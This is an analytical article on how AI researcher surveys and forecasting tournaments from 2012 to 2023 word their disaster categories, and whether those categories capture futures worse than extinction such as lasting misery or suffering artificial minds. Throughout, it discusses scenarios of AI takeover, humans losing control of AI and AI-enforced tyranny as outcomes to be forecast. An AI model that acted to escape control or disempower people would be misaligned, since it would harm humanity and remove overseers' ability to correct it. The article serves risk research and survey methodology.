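# Outcome categories in AI researcher surveys and forecasting tournaments

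## The surveys, the tournament and outcomes worse than extinction

In a survey or forecasting tournament about artificial intelligence (AI), an outcome category is the description of a possible future to which participants assign a probability. It can be as loose as "extremely bad" or as exact as a count of survivors. Organisers have used such categories since the first expert polls on the chance that AI will cause a global disaster, and the resulting percentages are widely quoted, often without the wording that participants saw. The wording matters most for futures in which people, or other beings able to suffer, go on existing in conditions so bad that extinction would have been better. These futures can fit a category defined by how bad the outcome is but be missed entirely by one defined by deaths, and readers can't tell from the percentage alone whether they were included.

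The longest-running series of such surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the Berkeley research group AI Impacts runs among people who have recently published at leading AI venues. Katja Grace has led it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024; AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method lists the 2024 results as still to come. The 2022 survey drew on two conferences and had 738 respondents. The 2023 survey drew on six venues and had 2,778, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on both surveys by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts reached in 2023 took part. They were paid $50, and their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Respondents work alone for about 15 minutes and give probabilities, dates or ratings. AI Impacts asks two kinds of question about disaster. In the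 long-run impact question, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and split 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The extinction-or-disempowerment question concerns "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

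The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. FRI counted 89 of them as superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 80 as experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and revised both in teams over four stages. They could earn money for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, FRI used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030, as Rose Hadshar explains in a post written with the institute. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and earned a better score the closer the prediction came. On AI, participants gave the probability that it would cause a certain number of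 deaths, or leave fewer than a certain number of people alive, by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

The tournament's experts were not a random sample of their fields. According to the tournament's report, as quoted in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many of the experts probably knew the subject's philosophical vocabulary, which an ordinary conference author answering the ESPAI may never have encountered.

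### Extinction, catastrophe and disempowerment

Human extinction means that no humans remain, but judging how bad that would be takes more care. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) points out that humanity will die out eventually, so only premature extinction can count as a disaster, and that replacement by flourishing successors, including artificial ones, need not be a loss from an impartial point of view. Surveys rarely address these points, and an outcome in which no humans remain counts as extinction whatever comes after them.

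An existential catastrophe is a wider notion. It covers extinction and also any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war after which a small population lives at subsistence level and technological civilisation never returns, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to hold the whole world permanently while most people live very poorly. To say how large the loss must be, Greaves uses extinction as the measure. Let E(V) be the expected value of the future on present evidence, E(V; C) its expected value if an event C happens, and E(V; X) its expected value if humanity went extinct at once and without pain. On the definition that Greaves leans towards, C is an existential catastrophe if

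E(V) − E(V; C) > α × [E(V) − E(V; X)]

where α is a large fraction. Greaves mentions 90% and allows that 50% would also be reasonable.

On an illustrative scale, extinction is worth 0 and the future we can now expect is worth 100. A permanent collapse to subsistence, worth 5, would destroy 95% of the expected value, and extinction would destroy 100%. A future of lasting misery might be worth −40, which would mean a loss of 140%. All three count as existential catastrophes when the threshold α is 90%. The formula sets a minimum loss but no maximum, so it includes futures worse than extinction without putting them in a separate category. Someone who reports a 10% chance of existential catastrophe therefore hasn't said how much of that 10% comes from futures worse than extinction.

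Disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to steer their collective future. They could still live comfortably, as pets do, or they could live in misery.

An outcome worse than extinction is a future that someone judges worse than one with no people in it, usually because it holds vast and lasting suffering. This judgement is ethical, so people who agree on every fact about a future can still disagree about whether it is worse than extinction. Totalists measure the goodness of a future by the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare, so they judge a future worse than extinction when the total welfare of the lives still to come is negative. People who give strong priority to reducing suffering will judge more futures worse than extinction, including some in which most lives go well. Others think humanity's survival matters for reasons apart from welfare, and they may prefer even a grim future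 to extinction. Greaves notes that some philosophers doubt that premature extinction would itself be very bad, either because of their views on people who never come to exist or because of the harm humans do to other species. Greaves adds that these philosophers would probably still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe.

This creates a problem for survey design. A bare question about the chance of "an outcome worse than extinction" would measure both what respondents expect to happen and which outcomes they consider worse than extinction. A respondent could give a low answer because they are confident about the future or because they believe almost nothing is worse than extinction.

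### Five test outcomes

Describing futures by what happens in them avoids some of this difficulty. The following five differ in who survives, who rules and who suffers, and readers can check any wording against them to see which it covers.

1. Everyone dies, and no suffering follows.
2. Humans lose control to AI but live tolerably.
3. Humans live on in lasting misery under AI.
4. Humans live on in lasting misery under a human regime that AI keeps in power.
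5. Vast numbers of sentient artificial minds suffer, whatever happens to humans.

Outcome 1 is the benchmark. Outcome 2 may be an existential catastrophe if humanity would otherwise have achieved far more, but there is little reason to prefer that nobody had lived tolerable lives. Only outcomes 3 to 5 could be worse than extinction. Whether they are depends on how severe the misery is, how long it lasts and how many it affects, as well as on the ethical views above.

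Outcomes 3 and 4 might feel the same to the people living through them, but the difference matters when a question mentions the cause. In outcome 4 the AI may do exactly what its owners want, so a category limited to humans losing control of AI would include outcome 3 but not outcome 4. It is also doubtful whether "the human species" has lost power when a few humans hold all of it. Greaves's totalitarian regime belongs in outcome 4.

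Outcome 5 raises a different difficulty because its victims are not human. Greaves's definition counts the welfare of non-human beings, but many survey questions ask about effects "on humanity", which a respondent can fairly read as humans only. Outcome 5 can also occur alongside the other outcomes. If everyone dies and suffering artificial minds remain, a question about extinction would cover only the deaths. If humans prosper while the artificial minds suffer, a respondent who reads "humanity" as humans only might rate the future "extremely good".

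### Including, excluding and leaving open

A question can include an outcome worse than extinction, exclude it, or leave the decision to the respondent.

A question includes an outcome when its wording names the outcome or clearly covers it. The Forecasting Research Institute did something close to this after the XPT. One forecast in its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers "very low self-reported well-being" alongside extinction and major declines in population. That includes the human misery in outcomes 3 and 4, provided the victims can report it, but not the misery of artificial minds in outcome 5. When respondents give a single probability for several outcomes together, nobody can tell how much of it is for misery.

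A death threshold defines disaster by how many people die or remain alive, so it does not count misery. Eight billion people in permanent torment would not meet it. If a war killed a billion people on the way to outcome 4, the war would meet the threshold, and the probability would be the same whether the survivors then lived well or terribly. Organisers have a good reason to accept this limitation, because a later judge can count the dead, whereas permanence and misery are much harder to establish. Greaves describes a dictatorship that AI has made permanent. Only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else still reasonably hopes to overthrow it. No judge outside that circle could settle a forecast about whether the regime would last for ever.

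When a category is evaluative and the organisers have not spelled out its limits, the respondent decides what belongs in it. "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" is such a category. The "e.g." marks extinction as an example, so the category covers everything extremely bad. Likewise, AI Impacts offers "rapid growth in human flourishing" as an example of an extremely good outcome, and few readers would take it for the only one. Because the five probabilities must add to 100%, a respondent who thinks outcome 3 is possible has to include its probability in one of the five categories, and "extremely bad" is the natural one.

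Survey respondents may not follow the logic of the wording, because the example directs their attention. A researcher who reads "human extinction" may estimate only the chance of extinction and never think about misery. Another may think of dictatorship and include it. AI Impacts concedes that it is not entirely clear which extremely bad outcomes its respondents imagine. The long-run impact question therefore does not exclude outcomes worse than extinction, but its results are not an estimate of how likely those outcomes are.

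### Comparing a broad category with a narrow one

If every case of A is also a case of B, a coherent forecast cannot give A a higher probability than B, because B's probability includes all of A's. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance must therefore give "extinction or lasting misery" at least 10%. AI Impacts applies the same rule to time, arguing that a 5% chance of disaster within 100 years implies at least a 5% chance of disaster ever.

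The rule applies strictly when one person answers both questions under the same assumptions. If only one question assumes HLMI, the answers need adjusting before they can be compared. When different people answer the questions, the rule holds only roughly. AI Impacts randomly assigned the three variants of the extinction-or-disempowerment question, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint) confirms that no respondent saw more than one. A narrower variant can therefore receive a higher probability than a broader one without anyone contradicting themselves, either because the groups differ by chance or because the narrower wording brings a vivid danger to mind.

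It is tempting to go further and subtract. If the typical answer for extinction is 5%, and the typical answer for a broader category that contains it is also 5%, then surely respondents see nothing in the broader category except extinction? With medians, the usual way of reporting these surveys, the inference fails. Suppose that three people answer both questions:

| Respondent | Extinction | Broader category | Share given to something other than extinction |
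|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 5% | 5 points |
| B | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| C | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5 points |
| Mean | 5% | 13.3% | 8.3 points |

Both medians are 5%, so their difference is zero. But two of the three respondents, A and C, assign some probability to something other than extinction, and C assigns it 20 percentage points. The median is the middle respondent's answer, so it doesn't change however far the respondents above the middle raise their figures. The middle respondent may also differ between the two questions.

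AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) required each respondent's five probabilities on the long-run impact question to add to 100%. The means also add to 100%, but the medians are 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add to 75%.

Means can be subtracted. In the table, 13.3% minus 5% gives 8.3 points, the average probability that the three respondents assigned to the rest of the broader category. However, a few very high answers can move a mean a long way, and C alone accounts for most of that gap. When separate random groups answer the two questions, the difference in means also includes the sampling error of both groups, and it can't show how many people put any weight on the remainder. An analyst needs both answers from each person to work that out.

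## 2012 to 2021: from "existential catastrophe" to "extremely bad"

In 2012 and 2013, before the first ESPAI, Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of people who worked on AI or its theory. Their survey, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), asked respondents to suppose that HLMI would exist at some point and to split 100% among five long-run impacts on humanity: "extremely good", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The definition of HLMI was less demanding than the ESPAI's, since HLMI only had to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

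| Group | Replies | Extremely good | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17% | 17% | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 28% | 12% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 31% | 13% | 6% |
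| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 20% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 24% | 13% | 18% |

These percentages are means. Participants in the 2012 conferences gave 42% of the replies, so their answers strongly affect the overall 18%. Weighted by replies, the mean for the worst option is about 22% in the two conference groups and about 7% among the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors. Differences in who chose to reply may also have affected the results. The conference groups had attended events that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, whereas only a tenth of the Greek association answered. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a known critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased.

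Bostrom's *Existential Risk* had already defined the phrase in brackets, "existential catastrophe", to cover both the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the loss of its potential. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* makes a similar point about individuals, for whom a "terminal" outcome could be death, permanent severe brain injury or a lifetime prison sentence. Under this definition, the worst option covers outcome 1 (everyone dies) and outcomes 3 and 4 (lasting human misery under AI or under a human regime). It also covers outcome 2 (tolerable life under AI) if losing control prevents humanity from achieving most of what it could have. It is less clear whether the option covers outcome 5 (the suffering of artificial minds), because the definition refers to intelligent life but the question was about humanity.

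The online form didn't define "existential catastrophe", so respondents had to know the meaning already. Many in the conference groups probably knew it, since one of the 2012 events was about the impacts and risks of artificial general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom assumed that most people in the other two groups had never heard of them. Someone new to the phrase could easily think it meant a catastrophe that ends humanity's existence. Part of the gap between 22% and 7% may therefore come from people reading the option differently, although a difference in outlook is the more obvious explanation. Specialists haven't settled the meaning either. Greaves wrote in 2023 that it was "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to.

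A much older poll, described by Müller and Bostrom, asked about control. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, and one question concerned the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial. "Takeover" includes outcomes 2 and 3, in which AI rules, but not outcome 4, in which humans rule. It also doesn't distinguish between tolerable and miserable lives under the machines.

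### The 2016 survey

AI Impacts built on Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire for the first ESPAI, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) responded. The invitation did not mention the survey's content.

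AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* contains the long-run impact question. After a reminder of what HLMI meant, respondents were asked to assume that it "will at some point exist" and to say how positive or negative they expected its overall impact to be "on humanity, in the long run". They answered by assigning probabilities, adding to 100%, to five kinds of impact. The table shows these options with the median answers from 2016 and from a 2019 survey by another team.

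| Option | Median, 2016 | Median, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 2% |

The important change from Müller and Bostrom's version is in the last pair of brackets, which now contain only an example of an extremely bad outcome, human extinction. Müller and Bostrom had put "existential catastrophe" there, a defined term that also covers the loss of humanity's potential.

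Neither category contains the other. Suppose people live pleasantly for a million years but achieve only a small fraction of what they could have. On Bostrom's definition this is an existential catastrophe, yet few people would call it an extremely bad impact on humanity. Suppose instead that AI causes a war that kills most people, and the survivors rebuild over several centuries. Because humanity recovers, the war is not an existential catastrophe, and a respondent who knew the definition would have put it under a milder option in the earlier poll. In 2016 the same respondent could have called it extremely bad, although the words "in the long run" are a reason not to.

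Outcomes 3 and 4 fit the 2016 category on any ordinary reading. Lasting human misery caused by HLMI is an extremely bad impact on humanity, whether an AI or a dictator is in charge. Grace and colleagues list the item as a question about the "welfare implications of HLMI", which also suggests that they meant it to cover more than survival.

For outcome 2, the answer depends on the respondent's values and on what they compare it with, which the question doesn't specify. A respondent might call the impact neutral if they compare tolerable life under AI with life today, but extremely bad if they compare it with a future in which humans govern themselves and flourish, particularly if they value self-government for its own sake.

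Outcome 5 belongs in the category only if "impact on humanity" includes the impact on minds that are not human. Some respondents would have given it little weight on either reading. The survey also included a question about what people misunderstand about AI research when they worry about its future risks. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), only six of the 74 answers that described a misunderstanding fall under expecting AI to be "human-like or sentient", but a researcher who considers sentient AI a popular misconception is unlikely to assign much probability to its suffering.

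The worst option on the scale was "extremely bad", so a respondent who thought lasting misery far worse than extinction had to include both in the same figure. AI Impacts described the median answer as a 5% chance of outcomes near "'human extinction' levels of bad", and added that it might reflect the misuse of small probabilities. This description uses extinction as a rough measure of severity, which fits the question better than treating it as the only outcome. A small random group of respondents could also comment on how they had interpreted the question.

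Some forecasts were much darker than the median. About 3% of respondents in 2016 gave the worst option a probability of at least 50%, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). Their answers don't show whether they expected extinction or something else.

### The 2019 survey

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked machine learning researchers the question again in late 2019, with some replies arriving in March 2020 after a technical error. They contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences and recontacted the 352 people who had answered in 2016. The long-run impact question received 373 answers. The median for the worst option fell to 2%, and the mean was 7%.

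The worst option had the same wording as in 2016, so its wording can't explain the lower median. A possible cause is the change in the definition of HLMI. Newly contacted researchers read about machines that could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. Returning respondents saw the stricter 2016 definition, which covers every task. Respondents could reasonably expect fewer extreme results, good or bad, from the less capable machines.

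Zhang and colleagues looked for such an effect by turning each person's answers into a score. They multiplied the five probabilities by +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2, in order from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and added the results. People who saw the older definition scored 0.15 points lower on average, making them slightly less optimistic, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The comparison also can't separate the effect of the definition from differences between the people, because everyone who saw the older version had also taken part in 2016.

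Among the 68 people who answered the question in both years, the average score changed by less than 0.01. In the full samples it rose from 0.52 to about 0.6. Neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.08 for the full samples), so there is little reason to think that researchers had become much less worried. The fall in the median from 5% to 2% may partly reflect the new sample, the new definition and the habit of answering in round numbers. If many people choose between 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, a small shift in the sample can move the median from one to the next.

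The score is a poor guide to outcomes worse than extinction because it counts everything in the bottom category as −2, whether painless extinction or endless misery. An equal probability of an "extremely good" future also cancels out either outcome.

In their supplementary material, Zhang and colleagues describe the 2% as concerning the possibility that HLMI could lead to human extinction, omitting "extremely bad" and "e.g." This treats the example as the whole category, so any probability that respondents had assigned to lasting misery now appears as a probability of extinction. They also report that 11% of respondents assigned all 100% to the two good options, leaving nothing for extinction or anything worse.

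Comparing means with means is a better test of the change in wording. Under "existential catastrophe", the Greek researchers averaged 6% and the most-cited authors 8%. Under "e.g. human extinction", the 2019 respondents averaged 7%. The earlier groups were tiny and were given a different definition of HLMI, so this comparison could easily miss a modest effect. Still, there is no sign that the new wording made a large difference among technical researchers. Opinion later shifted much more while the wording stayed the same, with AI Impacts reporting a mean of 14% in 2022.

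### Asking about lost value

In May 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, surveyed people who study those risks for a living. The survey went to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres, or recently departed from OpenAI. Forty-four replied. Both of its questions asked how likely it was for "the overall value of the future" to be "drastically less than it could have been". They differed in the cause:

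- The research question added "as a result of humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%.
- In the intentions question, the cause was AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". The median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

Answers ranged from about 2% on both questions to 98% on the first and 96% on the second. On the intentions question, the mean was 80% among MIRI staff and about 28% among respondents who named another employer.

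These figures are far above the ESPAI medians, but the wording is only one possible reason. The respondents had chosen careers in AI risk and knew that a MIRI researcher was asking. The questions also differed in substance, because the ESPAI asked how good or bad HLMI's impact on humanity would be, whereas these compared the future with a better one, so even a pleasant future could fall far short. In the better world described in the notes to the research question, ten thousand leading researchers might have the equivalent of 200 years to work on AI safety before anyone built highly capable AI.

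Because the category is defined by value, it includes outcomes worse than extinction, which lose even more value than extinction does. Greaves's definition of existential catastrophe includes them for the same reason. "The overall value of the future" also isn't limited to humans, so the suffering of artificial minds in outcome 5 counts for anyone who thinks it matters morally.

The causes named in the questions can still exclude some of these futures. In outcome 4, the AI may be doing what the dictator who deployed it intended, so the intentions question doesn't cover it. The research question includes it only if more technical research would have prevented the dictatorship. One respondent took a broad view of what such research could achieve and listed "robust resistance to authoritarianism" among the problems a massive effort might fix. Another pointed out that the people deploying AI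 may have aims that conflict with the value of the future, so systems that disobey them could sometimes improve it. For that reason, this person's answer would have dropped from 56% to 38% if they had taken the intentions question literally.

The wording also can't separate outcomes worse than extinction from milder losses. Suppose three respondents each see a 70% chance of a future worth 100, the best available, and divide the remaining 30% differently:

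| Respondent | Mediocre future (worth 20) | Extinction (worth 0) | Lasting misery (worth −100) | Answer | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 30% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 76 |
| E | 0% | 30% | 0% | 30% | 70 |
| F | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50 |

All three answer 30% if they regard an 80% loss as drastic, even though F expects a far worse future than D and assigns two-thirds of that 30% to lasting misery.

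At least one respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, found the wording confusing because it could describe a great future that might have been better still, a destroyed world, or a future with "very negative utility". The respondent chose 20% as a compromise, and would have given a higher figure on the broad reading and a lower one if the questions had covered only destroyed or negative futures.

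"Drastically" was also open to interpretation. In discussion after the survey, its organiser suggested that losing even 10% of humanity's potential could qualify as an existential catastrophe, while other commenters thought that most of it had to be lost. The organiser accepted that a numerical threshold would have been better. A threshold would settle how mediocre a future must be to count, but outcomes worse than extinction would qualify whether it was set at 10% or 90%.

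In another survey, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked people working on AI safety and governance for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. Their definition followed Bostrom's and expressly included cases in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. It also covered deliberate misuse, so outcome 4 qualified. The 75 respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Both figures are lower than those for the intentions question, even though that question required a narrower cause.

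Several differences could explain this. MIRI staff were about 19% of the respondents who named an employer in the May survey, and about 2% in this one. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked people to choose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. One of the survey's organisers thought some respondents might have read "existential catastrophe" as "extinction" despite the definition, and that a future of "drastically less" value might sound more likely.

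Readers of the results made the same substitution. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an August 2021 post on Astral Codex Ten, explains Müller and Bostrom's "existential catastrophe" as "eg human extinction". It then reports that 5% of the experts in the 2016 survey predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome, but the median respondent had actually given such an outcome a 5% chance. The post also concludes from Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's results that people in the field mostly put the probability that unaligned AI "will result in human extinction" at around 10%, although the survey question had explicitly included futures in which humanity survives.

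## 2022 and 2023: AI Impacts asks about extinction or severe disempowerment

In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Katja Grace (2022) called the levels of badness in the long-run impact question "ambiguous in retrospect". The worst category was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and Grace reported adding two questions to the second ESPAI that put extinction in the main wording instead of in brackets. AI Impacts also repeated the old question unchanged, so the new answers could help show what the old ones meant. In a March 2023 post, AI Impacts explained that Grace worried respondents might be including futures less bad than extinction in the worst category, but didn't mention futures worse than extinction.

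AI Impacts ran the survey from 12 June to 3 August 2022. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people, a random half of the authors from the 2021 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, and that 17% responded. In October 2023 AI Impacts repeated the survey with authors from six venues, the original two and four others. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the original two held very similar opinions to the full sample, so wider recruitment is unlikely to explain much of the change between the two years.

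### Three variants of one question

Every variant of the extinction-or-disempowerment question begins "What probability do you put on", then names a cause, and then continues "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The variants differ as follows:

- **AI advances:** the cause is "future AI advances", with no time limit.
- **Loss of control:** the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", again with no time limit.
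- **Within 100 years:** the cause is "future AI advances", and the question ends with "within the next 100 years". AI Impacts added this variant in 2023.

AI Impacts chose a category broader than extinction because it was also interested in scenarios that are "effectively the end of humanity" even though some people survive.

In 2022 AI Impacts gave one of the first two variants to a random subset of respondents, and 311 of the 738 respondents answered. In 2023 nearly all respondents answered one of the three variants. About half received the AI-advances variant, and about a quarter received each of the others. Respondents typed a single percentage and did not have to assume that HLMI would exist. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) has the long-run impact question in the third of seven parts and the extinction-or-disempowerment question near the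 end, after questions about AI safety.

The table sets the results beside those for the worst option of the long-run impact question.

| Question | N, 2022 | Mean, 2022 | Median, 2022 | N, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact: "extremely bad" | 559 | 14% | 5% | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |
| AI advances | 149 | 15.7% | 5% | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Loss of control | 162 | 20.5% | 10% | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
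| Within 100 years | not asked | – | – | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

In every row the mean is well above the median, because a minority gave very high answers. Answers also varied widely. The middle half spanned 19 percentage points in both years on the AI-advances variant, and 29 points on the loss-of-control variant. On the long-run impact question, 48% of respondents in 2022 gave the worst option a probability of at least 10%, while a quarter gave it 0%. In 2023, the share giving it at least 10% fell to 38%. The mean for the worst option was 9% in both 2016 and 2023, but 14% in 2022.

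### Which futures count as disempowerment

The word "similarly" means that disempowerment counts only if it is about as permanent and severe as extinction. The next table applies that standard to the five test outcomes. The 100-year variant covers the same outcomes as the AI-advances variant, but only if they happen within a century.

| Outcome | AI advances | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone dies | Included | Included if humans die because they can't control AI |
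| 2. Tolerable life under AI | Depends on the meaning of "severe" | Depends on the meaning of "severe" |
| 3. Lasting misery under AI | Included if permanent | Included if permanent |
| 4. Lasting misery under a human regime that AI keeps in power | Doubtful | Probably excluded |
| 5. Vast suffering of artificial minds | Only if humans are also extinct or disempowered | Only if humans are also extinct or disempowered through loss of control |

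Extinction is permanent, so a thousand years of misery followed by recovery would not meet the standard, though many people would call it extremely bad. Severity is less clear, because it could mean how much power humans lose or how bad the loss is for them. Outcome 2 counts in the first sense, because humans who live as well-kept pets have lost all their power. It counts in the second sense only if the respondent thinks comfortable captivity is about as bad as extinction.

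Outcome 3 counts on both readings, so the extinction-or-disempowerment question includes at least one kind of future that could be worse than extinction, and its results are not estimates of extinction alone. But the wording doesn't draw attention to suffering. A respondent might take "disempowerment" to mean humans in torment or humans with no important decisions left to make.

It is doubtful that outcome 4 counts as extinction or severe disempowerment, because humans still rule. The loss-of-control variant of the question probably excludes it, because those humans control their AI. Respondents did take this kind of danger seriously. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,345 of them how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Those ratings are not probabilities, and Grace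 and colleagues note that a scenario may cause concern because it is likely or because it would be disastrous. The scenario also includes oppressive governments that aren't permanent, so outcome 4 is only its worst version.

Whether Outcome 5 falls in the category depends only on what happens to humans, so the suffering of artificial minds doesn't by itself affect the answer.

### The higher median for loss of control

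In both years, the median probability was 10% for extinction or severe disempowerment caused by losing control of AI, and 5% for the same outcome caused by AI advances in general. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause this outcome, so a consistent respondent would not give it the higher probability.

Grace called this result weird and said it might be because different people answered the two variants and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. The AI Impacts results page also mentions chance differences between the groups, and adds that respondents may have used the representativeness heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. Machines escaping human control is a very familiar picture, so adding that detail could make the outcome seem more likely, even though it rules out some of the ways the outcome could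 happen.

Grace was right about the divide. Few people answer 7% or 8%, so a median near those values tends to jump from 5% to 10%. In 2023, the share of respondents answering 10% or more ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% across the three variants. The 51.4% must be for loss of control, the only variant with a median of 10%, and it corresponds to about 340 of 661 people. If ten of those 340 had answered 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

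The means don't jump in this way, and they were higher for loss of control in both years, which makes chance a weaker explanation. The published standard deviations allow a rough test. In 2022 the gap was 4.8 points with a standard error of about 2.7, and random assignment alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. In 2023 the gap was 3.2 points, but the groups were much bigger and the standard error was only about 1.2, so chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The wording probably raised the answers, but by much less than the doubled median suggests.

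The representativeness heuristic could explain that, and so could a misreading. Some respondents may have taken "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as a given and estimated the chance of disaster if humans can't control AI, which could reasonably be higher than the chance of disaster from AI in general.

Grace's summary made the result look less odd than it was by calling the same outcome "x-risk" (existential risk) in the loss-of-control variant and "human extinction" in the other. One reader commented that the higher figure for loss of control had seemed unsurprising at first, since existential risk is the broader notion. Only the exact wording of the questions showed that this explanation was wrong.

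The 100-year variant's mean of 14.4% is consistent with the 16.2% for the same question without a time limit, since the risk within a century can't exceed the total risk. Taken literally, the figures mean that respondents expected almost 90% of the risk to fall within a century. But they may have paid little attention to the time limit, and the gap of 1.8 points is small enough to be chance.

### Do the matching medians show what "extremely bad" meant?

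Because the median answers on extinction or disempowerment were close to those on the long-run impact question, Grace and colleagues wrote that most of the "extremely bad" answers might refer to extinction or similar disempowerment, rather than outcomes that "would have been less severe". Grace had similarly written in 2022 that the old figures did not seem to come from respondents "catastrophizing merely disastrous AI outcomes".

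This reasoning leaves out outcomes worse than extinction. Suppose a respondent gave 5% to "extremely bad" with a permanent, AI-enforced tyranny in mind. That future is no milder than extinction and may not count as disempowerment of the human species, so it may fit neither of the possibilities that Grace and colleagues compared. Lasting misery under AI, by contrast, already counts as disempowerment, so the comparison doesn't separate it out. Even if their conclusion is correct, it doesn't show how much of the 5% was for extinction and how much was for something worse.

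Equal medians are also weak evidence that respondents answered both questions the same way. Among respondents who took their first degree in Asia, the 2023 medians differed, at 5% for "extremely bad" and 10% for extinction or disempowerment.

The means, however, are higher for extinction or disempowerment than for "extremely bad", by 1.7 points in 2022 (15.7% against 14%) and by 7.2 points in 2023 (16.2% against 9%). The 2023 gap is 10.4 points with the loss-of-control variant and 5.4 points with the 100-year variant. "Extremely bad" seems to be the broader category, since it can include extinction, most kinds of permanent disempowerment and other terrible outcomes. Subtracting the mean for extinction or disempowerment from the mean for "extremely bad" should then give the average probability of those other outcomes. A probability can't be negative, so at least one assumption behind the subtraction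 is wrong.

One of those assumptions is that "extremely bad" contains everything in the other category. A tolerable life under AI could be severe disempowerment without being extremely bad. Let *x* be the average probability of outcomes that are extremely bad but involve neither extinction nor disempowerment, such as outcome 4 on a strict reading. Let *y* be the average probability of extinction or disempowerment that respondents would not call extremely bad. If people answered both questions consistently and under the same assumptions, the outcomes common to both categories would cancel out, leaving

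mean for "extremely bad" − mean for extinction or disempowerment = *x* − *y*

For 2023 this gives *x* − *y* = −7.2 points. The equation holds if *x* is 0 and *y* is 7.2, or if *x* is 4 and *y* is 11.2. It also holds if *x* is the full 9 points and *y* is 16.2, in which case the two categories do not overlap. The means are therefore compatible with respondents having assigned anywhere from none to all of the 9 points to other terrible outcomes.

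The change between 2022 and 2023 is a further reason for doubt. The mean for "extremely bad" fell by five points. If most of that category had been extinction or disempowerment, the other question should have shown a similar fall. Instead, the mean on the AI-advances variant rose by half a point. Even with the wide margin of error from the small 2022 group, any fall would have been at most about three points.

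AI Impacts kept the wording of both questions but reports some changes to the order and flow of the 2023 survey. About half the respondents rated the eleven scenarios, including misinformation and inequality, before answering the long-run impact question, which may have altered which outcomes they considered extreme. The probability given to the worst option fell, and most of the difference seems to have gone to "on balance good", which rose from 26% to 29%, and "more or less neutral", which rose from 18% to 21%.

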